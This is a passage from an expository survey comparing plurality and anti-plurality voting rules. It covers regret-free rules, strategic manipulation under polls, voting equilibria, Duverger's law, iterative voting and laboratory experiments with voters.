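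A voter who learns who won can rule out many of the ways the others might have voted. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, say that a sincere voter regrets their ballot if some other ballot would have done at least as well in every case consistent with the announced winner, and better in at least one. A rule is regret-free if sincere voters never regret their ballots.

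The two rules differ more sharply on this test. With more than two voters and more than two candidates, plurality always fails. Anti-plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order passes exactly when n ≥ m − 1, which is also the condition under which it has no obvious misreports.

Plurality is not regret-free because it counts only first places. Suppose some voter could gain by abandoning their favourite when x wins. Another voter with the same favourite who ranks x last would cast the same sincere vote and face the same situations, but would have nothing to lose by abandoning it, because any change from x is an improvement. Arribillaga and colleagues use this argument to prove that a tops-only rule is regret-free only if no single voter can ever manipulate it. With three or more candidates, only dictatorships meet this condition.

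Under anti-plurality, a voter whose last choice has won has already done everything possible to stop it. If some other candidate x has won, the voter can gain only by moving their veto to x, since moving it to another losing candidate could help only z, the voter's last choice. But the voter cannot rule out the situation described above, where the others have vetoed everyone except x and z, and vetoing x instead of z would change the winner from x to z.

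A small committee can avoid the condition on n by letting one member's ranking break ties, though this gives that member more influence than the rest. Arribillaga and colleagues show that anti-plurality is regret-free under this tie-breaking rule for any number of voters and candidates. Another member who considers vetoing the winner must allow for the possibility that the tie-breaking member ranks z second and would choose z next.

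### What a poll gives away

An accurate poll that names only the expected winner puts voters in the same position before the election. Reijngoud and Endriss studied this case in 2012, as part of a general model in which a poll may reveal the winner, the scores or other facts about the ballots. According to Arribillaga and colleagues, Reijngoud and Endriss proved that a single voter cannot manipulate anti-plurality in this case when n + 2 ≥ 2m. With ten candidates, this condition requires at least 18 voters. The later theorem shows that nine are enough.

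Publishing the scores removes the protection. Each rule depends on only one set of counts, so a voter who knows those counts can work out what each possible ballot would do. Suppose all 100 voters rank c last, so that a and b tie with no vetoes and a wins alphabetically. A voter with the ranking b a c who knows only that a is winning can't rule out that the other 99 voters will veto b. In that case, moving this voter's veto from c to a would elect c. But if the poll reports 100 vetoes against c, the voter can safely veto a and elect b. An organiser who chooses anti-plurality because it resists manipulation by uninformed voters should therefore not publish veto counts before voting ends.

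Head-to-head figures can be just as useful to a manipulator. Gori (2021) considered voters who know, for each pair of candidates, how many people prefer one to the other. Arribillaga and colleagues report his theorem that, with three or more candidates, such voters can manipulate every rule that treats voters alike and never elects a dominated candidate. Plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order is one of these rules. Anti-plurality is not, because it can elect a dominated candidate, but the example of the 100 voters shows that it can be manipulated too. If c loses to both a and b by 100 to 0, everyone must rank c last, and the voter again knows that vetoing a is safe.

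An organised group can still manipulate anti-plurality. In Profile 2 from the second section, A's 70 supporters need no poll to do so. If 35 of them veto B and 35 veto C, A wins however the other 30 vote, because A can receive at most 30 vetoes.

### When ties remain ties

The thresholds so far depend heavily on the tie-breaking order. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025) use no such order in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, and instead treat the whole set of tied winners as the result. They compare results by Kelly's strict standard, under which one set is better than a different set only if each of its members is at least as good as every member of the other. A misreport succeeds if it gives a better result in at least one situation consistent with what the voter knows, and a better or identical result in all the others.

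| Rule | Candidates | Voters | What a single manipulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 or more | 2 or 3 | Even every ballot is not enough |
| Plurality | 3 or more | 4 or more | The winners |
| Anti-plurality | 3 | n − 1 divisible by 3 | More than the winners |
| Anti-plurality | 3 | Any other number | The winners |
| Anti-plurality | 4 or more | Fewer than m − 1 | Even every ballot is not enough |
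| Anti-plurality | 4 or more | m − 1 or more | More than the winners |

Borda's rule does worst, since with three or more candidates the names of the winners are always enough.

Four voters are enough under plurality because a voter whose favourite is losing to their last choice can vote for their second choice and create a tie. With three voters, an outright winner has at least two first-place votes, so a voter who ranks someone else first cannot create a tie.

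The condition about divisibility by 3 comes from one case in which the misreport fails. Suppose a voter with the ranking a b c hears that a and b are tied for the win with v vetoes each, so c has at least v + 1. Moving the voter's veto from c to b makes a the only winner if c has at least v + 2 vetoes, but produces a tie between a and c if c has exactly v + 1. The tie requires n = 3v + 1. This is possible with 100 voters, so the voter can't be sure the misreport will work. It is impossible with 99 or 101, so the misreport is safe.

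With four or more candidates, anti-plurality seems to do much better, but this depends on how voters compare sets of winners. If a, b and c are tied and a voter's misreport removes c, their least favourite of the three, Kelly's standard does not count this as a gain because a and b belong to both sets. Fishburn's less strict standard does. Berzi and colleagues prove that, under Fishburn's standard, knowing only who the winners are can be enough for a voter to manipulate anti-plurality whenever m does not divide n − 1. With 100 voters and ten candidates, for example, anti-plurality can be manipulated by such a voter under Fishburn's standard but not under Kelly's.

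If a fair lottery breaks the tie, Fishburn's standard is the more realistic of the two here, because removing the worst candidate from the draw improves the voter's prospects however strongly they prefer one candidate to another.

### When caution is a poor guide

The results that favour anti-plurality all assume that voters give great weight to the worst that could happen. Barberà and Dutta's voters consider their last choice first. In both the regret test and Reijngoud and Endriss's model, a single bad situation is enough to rule out a misreport, however unlikely that situation is.

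Ignorance alone does not require this attitude. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin gives axioms for three ways of choosing when a person knows nothing about the probabilities. One compares the worst cases first, another looks at the best case, and the third, the principle of insufficient reason, treats every possibility as equally likely.

In the three-voter table, a voter who follows the third approach should vote sincerely under both rules, however strong their preferences are. With three voters and five candidates, the same approach favours misreporting under anti-plurality. For the voter with the ranking b c d a e, the sincere ballot elects a with probability 64%, while vetoing a elects b with the same probability.

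Most voters have some idea of who is popular, so they can weigh the risks by expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. For the voter in the table with the ranking c b a, let c be worth 1, a be worth 0 and b be worth u, where u is between 0 and 1.

Under anti-plurality, suppose each of the other two voters independently vetoes a with probability 80%, b with 10% and c with 10%. The chances of winning are:

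| Ballot | c (favourite) | b | a (last choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto a (sincere) | 17% | 81% | 2% |
| Veto b | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Vetoing b gives higher expected utility if 0.80 > 0.17 + 0.81u, that is, if u is below 7/9. A voter who likes b only moderately would gain a lot on average by vetoing it, but a protective voter would not, because the veto raises the risk of electing a from 2% to 20%.

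For plurality, suppose each of the other two votes for a with probability 50%, b with 40% and c with 10%:

| Ballot | c (favourite) | b | a (last choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for c (sincere) | 19% | 16% | 65% |
| Vote for b | 1% | 64% | 35% |

Here the misreport is better if u is above 3/8. It removes most of the favourite's chance of winning but reduces the risk of the worst result, so it suits voters who like b nearly as much as their favourite. Under anti-plurality, the misreport increases both the favourite's chance and the risk of the worst result, so it suits voters who much prefer c to b. The more certain these voters are that others will veto a, the less reason they have to veto it themselves.

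## Predicting the result when every voter is strategic

In the last anti-plurality example of the previous section, some supporters of c had a reason to veto b instead of a because each of the others had an 80% chance of vetoing a. But the others may reason the same way, and if many of them stop vetoing a, the 80% is wrong. When every voter is strategic, a prediction has to be self-consistent, meaning that each ballot makes sense given what the voter expects and the expectations fit the ballots.

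Myerson and Weber (1993) turned this idea into a definition in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*. Since one more vote matters only in a near-tie for first place, let pᵢⱼ be the probability that a near-tie, if there is one, is between candidates i and j, and let uᵢ be the voter's utility if i wins. The value to this voter of giving i one more point is then proportional to

Rᵢ = Σ pᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other candidates j. A plurality voter should vote for the candidate with the highest R, and an anti-plurality voter should veto the one with the lowest.

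*Approval Voting*, an introduction to that rule, gives an example with three candidates. A voter has utilities of 10 for x, 5 for y and 0 for z, and thinks a near-tie has a 70% chance of being between x and y, 20% between x and z, and 10% between y and z. The values of R are 5.5 for x, −3 for y and −2.5 for z. The voter should vote sincerely for x under plurality. Under anti-plurality, the voter should veto y, the second choice, because y is the rival x will probably have to beat.

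In a voting equilibrium, all voters choose their ballots in this way, and the tie probabilities are consistent with the resulting totals. For example, if j's expected total is higher than k's, then a tie between i and j must be far more likely than one between i and k. Myerson and Weber prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

### A divided majority under plurality

*Approval Voting* applies the definition to an electorate where 60% of the voters like two candidates almost equally and detest the third. With 300 voters, the utilities are:

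| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

C's supporters are indifferent between A and B, so their preferences are not linear orders. C is the Condorcet loser, losing to both A and B by 180 to 120. Plurality has three equilibria:

| Close race that voters expect | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 180 | 0 | 120 | A |
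| B and C | 0 | 180 | 120 | B |
| A and C or B and C, equally likely | 90 | 90 | 120 | C |

In the first row, B's supporters think that a vote for B would be wasted, so they vote for A. B then gets no votes, which confirms what they thought. In the third row, A and B seem equally likely to beat C, so neither candidate's supporters have a reason to switch, and the Condorcet loser wins. Something similar happened in New York's 1970 election for the US Senate, when two candidates split the liberal vote and the Conservative won with 39%.

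Plurality tends to leave only two serious candidates, a pattern known as Duverger's law after the political scientist Maurice Duverger. Myerson (1999) explains in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* why the third equilibrium is unstable. If a poll put B slightly behind A, some of B's supporters would switch to A. B would then fall further behind, and more would switch.

Duverger's law does not determine which two candidates remain. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) show that when voters have strict preferences among three candidates, almost any electorate has, for each pair of candidates, an equilibrium in which only those two get votes. If everyone expects a close race between A and B, C's supporters will vote for whichever of the two they prefer, even if only slightly, and C will get no votes despite having the most supporters.

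Myerson uses this to explain how corrupt parties can survive. Suppose parties L1 and L2 offer the same left-wing policy and parties R1 and R2 offer the same right-wing policy, but L1 and R1 are corrupt. If voters expect L1 and R1 to be the main contenders, as in past elections, a left-wing voter who switches to L2 risks helping R1. All voters would prefer both sides to switch to the clean parties, but no voter can make that happen alone.

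### The same voters under anti-plurality

If the 300 voters veto sincerely, C gets 180 vetoes, and C's supporters divide the other 120 equally between A and B. Strategic voters would instead veto whichever of the two main contenders they like less:

| Close race that voters expect | Vetoes against A | Vetoes against B | Vetoes against C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 150 | 150 | 0 | C |
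| A and C | 120 | 0 | 180 | B |
| B and C | 0 | 120 | 180 | A |

Each time, the candidate whom voters ignore gets no vetoes and wins, which contradicts the expectation. The contradiction is avoided only if all three candidates are serious contenders, with about 100 vetoes each. C's supporters still cast 60 vetoes against each of A and B, so 40 of A's supporters must veto B, 40 of B's must veto A, and the other 100 supporters of A and B must veto C.

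A's supporters all have the same utilities, so they will split like this only if vetoing B and vetoing C are equally good for them. That requires R to be the same for B and C:

−p_AB + 9p_BC = −10p_AC − 9p_BC.

If C is equally likely to tie with A or B, then p_AB = 28p_BC, so near-ties between A and B must be 28 times as likely as near-ties between C and either of them. *Approval Voting* finds the same ratio for Borda's rule, where A's supporters also have to choose which of B and C to put last.

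Under plurality, the majority can defeat C by agreeing on A or B. Under anti-plurality, C receives the same expected number of vetoes as the others, although 60% of the voters detest C. A's supporters and B's supporters would both like C to receive more vetoes, but each group also wants to use its own vetoes against the other's candidate.

Anti-plurality can protect corrupt parties even though it does not keep newcomers out. If everyone were sure that L2 or R2 would win, left-wing voters would veto R2 and right-wing voters would veto L2. L1 and R1 would have no vetoes, so one of them would win. Myerson calls this a barrier to exit, because a party becomes stronger when voters stop taking it seriously.

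### How the rules influence candidates' promises

The political scientist Gary Cox studied what candidates will promise when voters consider them all equally serious. Myerson, who summarises Cox's results, calls plurality a purely best-rewarding rule because a candidate gains only by becoming a voter's first choice. Under anti-plurality, which is purely worst-punishing, a candidate gains only by ceasing to be a voter's last choice.

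Suppose that candidates can promise one of two policies, Left or Right. Cox's threshold is the largest share of voters who can prefer Left while all m candidates still promise Right. If scores run from 1 to 0, the threshold is the average score on a ballot:

Q* = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)/m.

To see why, suppose one candidate switches to Left, which a share Q of the voters prefer. These voters rank that candidate first and everyone else ranks them last, so the candidate gets an average of Q points per voter. The average candidate gets Q*. If Q is below Q*, the candidate who switched scores below average and loses.

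The threshold is 1/m for plurality, (m − 1)/m for anti-plurality and 1/2 for Borda's rule. Under anti-plurality, three candidates can therefore all promise Right even when 60% of the voters prefer Left. If one candidate switches to Left, the 40% who prefer Right all veto that candidate, while the 60% split their vetoes between the other two, 30% each. The candidate who switched receives the most vetoes and loses.

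Plurality has the opposite problem. With ten serious candidates, one who appeals to slightly more than a tenth of the voters can win, even if the majority wants something else. In a related model, the winner can either give out money worth an average of €1 per voter or spend it on a public good worth more than that to everyone. With three candidates, all of them will promise the public good under plurality only if it is worth more than €3 per voter, while €1.50 is enough under anti-plurality.

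The threshold depends on how many candidates voters take seriously. If plurality leaves only two serious candidates, its threshold is 1/2, which gives neither a minority nor a majority undue weight. Anti-plurality tends to keep every candidate in contention, so its threshold stays high.

### Large electorates and repeated polls

Myerson and Weber restrict the probabilities of near-ties but do not calculate them. In *Comparison of scoring rules in Poisson voting games*, Myerson (2002) derives them from a model in which the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution with mean n, so exactly k people vote with probability e⁻ⁿnᵏ/k!.

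One of his examples is a majority cycle, in which a third of the voters report each of the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b. The three candidates have equally strong support, but plurality has equilibria in which voters ignore one of them. If everyone expects a race between a and b, a gets two thirds of the votes, b gets one third and c gets none. By symmetry, b or c can win if voters expect a different race. Plurality voters may even ignore a candidate whom everybody likes.

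Anti-plurality eliminates these equilibria, but voters have to take even a universally disliked candidate seriously. Durand and colleagues describe an example from Myerson in which such a candidate has a positive probability of winning.

Durand and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which voters' best replies to the expected ballot shares must reproduce those shares exactly in the limit. Under this definition, anti-plurality has no equilibrium for almost every three-candidate electorate. Myerson's equilibria still exist, but they rely on tiny differences between the candidates' totals that change as the electorate grows. Durand and colleagues doubt that real voters could coordinate so precisely.

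To see what might happen instead, they simulate an election campaign with up to 1,000 polls. After each poll, some voters change their ballots to the best reply to a weighted average of the polls so far. The share of voters who do this falls from about 91% at the second poll to 14% at the thousandth. The ballots settled in all 10,000 simulated elections under plurality and in none under anti-plurality.

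The simulation draws preferences from the large-electorate version of IAC, so its results are comparable with the sincere rates in the second section. The table gives the probability of electing the Condorcet winner when there is one:

| | Sincere voters | Strategic voters after polls |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 88.1% | 66.1% |
| Anti-plurality | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Anti-plurality never settles, so its second figure is an average over the campaign, weighted toward later polls. Approval voting elected the Condorcet winner in 99.96% of cases.

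Plurality falls to about two thirds largely because of how the campaign starts. The first poll is random and unrelated to the voters' preferences, and it focuses plurality voters on a pair of candidates that they never leave. A third of the time, the Condorcet winner is not in that pair. A first poll that reflected real support would usually include the Condorcet winner, so plurality should do better in practice than in this simulation.

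### Changing one ballot at a time

Members of a small committee might see the current count and take turns changing their votes until nobody wants to change again. This is called iterative voting. A member changes their vote only if this produces a winner they prefer, and picks the change that gives the best winner they can get. The process can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, where no single voter can gain by changing their vote.

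Reshef Meir and colleagues proved in 2010 that this process always stops under plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order, provided that any member who changes their vote switches to the candidate who then wins. In 2012, Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein, and separately Reyhani and Wilson, proved a similar result for anti-plurality when any member who changes their veto uses it against the current winner. Both pairs also showed that the process can continue forever under Borda's rule.

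A small version of the divided majority shows how the two rules differ. Three voters report a b c, three b a c, two c a b and two c b a. Under plurality, c leads with four votes, while a and b have three each. If a voter with the ranking a b c switches to b, then b and c tie with four votes each and b wins the alphabetical tie-break. No other voter can then get a result they prefer, so the process stops after one move. If a voter with the ranking b a c had moved first, a would have won.

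Anti-plurality takes three moves:

| Move | Vetoes against a | Against b | Against c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | 2 | 2 | 6 | a, on the tie-break |
| A b a c voter vetoes a instead of c | 3 | 2 | 5 | b |
| An a b c voter vetoes b instead of c | 3 | 3 | 4 | a, on the tie-break |
| A b a c voter vetoes a instead of c | 4 | 3 | 3 | b, on the tie-break |

If another a b c voter now vetoed b, c would win, so the process stops. Six of the ten voters rank c last, yet c loses only because ties are broken alphabetically.

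The members stop soon enough because they move one at a time and always know the exact count. In the simulated campaigns, a large share of the electorate reacts to the same poll, so too many voters can move and make the ignored candidate win.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. In the 300-voter election, C leads by 30 votes under plurality, so no single voter can change the winner. The process stops before anyone moves, and C wins despite being the Condorcet loser.

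### How much iterative voting can cost

Simina Brânzei and colleagues (2013) measured how much damage iterative voting can do. Their measure, a price of anarchy, is the largest possible gap between the sincere scores of the original winner and the candidate who wins when the process stops. If voters start with sincere ballots, the gap is at most one point under plurality, but it can grow at least in proportion to m under anti-plurality and at least in proportion to nm under Borda's rule, where m is the number of candidates and n the number of voters.

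The plurality bound holds because, with a sincere start, no voter ever has a reason to stop voting for the current winner, so the leading total never falls. A losing candidate gains a vote only when that vote is enough to win. The first vote a candidate gains must therefore bring them at least level with the original leader, so they must have started no more than one vote behind.

This measure uses the sincere count as the standard of quality. When C wins the 300-voter election, the measure is zero because C had the most sincere first places, even though 180 voters rank C last. The finding shows that plurality rarely ends up far from its sincere outcome when voters change their ballots one at a time, but not that the sincere outcome was good.

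### Who gains from insincere voting

Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) use a different standard in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, counting how many voters prefer the strategic winner to the sincere one. They also require a strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of any size can change its ballots and elect a winner whom all its members prefer. Nash equilibrium alone is too weak for this purpose. If three or more voters all prefer a to b but all vote for b, no single voter can change the result, although together they could elect a.

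The possible shares of voters who gain, in a large electorate, are:

| | Plurality | Anti-plurality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 candidates | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to all |
| m candidates | 1/2 to 1 − 1/m | 1/m to all |

The plurality bounds follow from counting the voters who prefer each winner. If more than half preferred the sincere winner to the strategic one, they could all vote for the sincere winner and make that candidate win, so at least half must gain from the strategic result. At least n/m voters rank the sincere winner first, and all of them are worse off.

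Under anti-plurality, a majority may be unable to restore its candidate as the winner. Suppose 66 voters report a b c and 34 report b a c. With sincere ballots, c gets all 100 vetoes and a wins the tie with b alphabetically. If the 34 veto a instead, b wins, so 34 voters gain and 66 lose. To restore a, the 66 would have to cast at least 34 vetoes against each of b and c, which takes 68 voters. If only 33 voters preferred b, the other 67 would have enough vetoes to elect a.

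The second section's example of a dominated winner is at the other extreme. Everyone reports b a c, but a wins the tie-break. One voter can elect b by vetoing a, and everybody prefers that outcome.

Demeze and colleagues also give an eight-voter example in which strategic voting has opposite effects under the two rules. Three voters rank the candidates b a c, one b c a, three a b c and one c a b. Under plurality, b beats a by four votes to three if everyone votes sincerely, but the c a b voter can vote for a and elect a on the tie-break. Under anti-plurality, a wins on the tie-break if everyone votes sincerely, but two of the b a c voters can elect b by vetoing a. In each case, half the voters prefer the new winner.

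Demeze and colleagues conclude that someone should choose plurality over anti-plurality to limit the worst possible harm, and anti-plurality if they care only about the best possible case. The bounds don't show how often either extreme occurs, or how much each voter gains or loses.

They also depend on groups being able to coordinate. Under plurality, any majority that can coordinate can elect whomever it likes, so a strong equilibrium never elects a candidate who loses a head-to-head vote. This rules out the equilibrium in which C wins the 300-voter election, and a majority cycle has no strong equilibrium. Demeze and colleagues cite earlier work on manipulation by a single voter, which does not require the result to be an equilibrium. Without that requirement, the share of voters who gain in large three-candidate elections ranges from one third to two thirds under plurality, and from almost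 nobody to everybody under anti-plurality.

### Experiments with voters

Most experiments use a divided majority. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) paid participants according to who won a series of three-candidate plurality elections. Everyone knew the distribution of preferences. Between half and two thirds of the voters belonged to the divided majority, so the Condorcet loser would win if everyone voted sincerely.

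Polls before the election significantly reduced how often the Condorcet loser won. The winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot, which suggests that voters used the order of names to coordinate. In a series of identical elections, voters also used earlier results to coordinate. When there were polls, the two majority candidates often took turns winning.

Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1996) compared plurality with approval voting and Borda's rule in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls*. Plurality elections generally became contests between two candidates, as Duverger's law predicts, while the other two rules often produced close three-way races. The Condorcet loser sometimes won under each rule. By the end of a series of elections, most votes were consistent with a single equilibrium, but the equilibrium differed between groups.

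Outside the laboratory, many but not all voters behave strategically. Durand and colleagues cite an estimate by Kawai and Watanabe that 64% to 89% of voters in Japanese plurality elections were strategic. Myatt (2007) argues in *Theory of Strategic Voting* that the prediction of complete coordination on two candidates depends critically on the assumption that voters have common knowledge of the electoral situation.

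Hardly anyone has tested anti-plurality on real voters. The 1996 study did not include it, and neither did Granić's *The problem of the divided majority* (2016), which compared only plurality, approval voting and Borda's rule. An exception is *Multiple votes, ballot truncation and the two-party system*, a laboratory experiment by Dellis, D'Evelyn and Sherstyuk (2011). According to Durand and colleagues, its participants often cast insincere ballots under anti-plurality, which led to close three-way ties, as the theory predicts.
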